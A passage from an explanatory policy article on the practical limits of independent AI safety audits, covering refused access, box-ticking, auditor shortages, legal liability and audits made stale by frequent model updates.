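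Companies will sometimes refuse auditors access, citing security. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw a negative conclusion if the company gives no adequate reason, as financial auditors may do. Otherwise, a company with a damaging record would be safer withholding it than forging a harmless one.

Sceptics also worry that audits will turn into box-ticking. Companies learn what auditors look for and may improve their scores without becoming safer. The Delve allegations, if true, describe audits with even less substance. The proposed remedy is to let auditors choose their own methods, keep some tests secret and widen the investigation when they find something odd. This makes results harder to compare and gives a lazy or friendly auditor more freedom to look in the wrong place. The remedy's success will depend largely on the body that inspects the auditors, which nobody has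 set up yet.

There may also be too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety evaluations of leading AI models. Suppose 200 of them were available. If an AAL-1 audit takes five people one month, they could do 480 a year, far more than the industry needs. But if an AAL-3 audit occupies 20 people full time, they could cover only ten companies. Security firms and universities could supply more staff, but those people would need training.

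Fear of lawsuits could further reduce the supply of audits. An honest report might lower a company's share price, and a small audit firm could not easily afford to defend itself in court. It might therefore turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted standards. They also warn that overly broad protection could leave neither the auditor nor the company liable when something goes wrong.

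Finally, Krywko emphasises in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A company that updates its model every month can make a three-week audit out of date almost as soon as the auditor publishes it. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit list the conditions on which its conclusion depends, such as the model version and the safety settings, and that the conclusion be suspended or downgraded when one of them changes. Software could detect some of these changes, but at AAL-1 the auditor would mostly have to rely on the company to report them.
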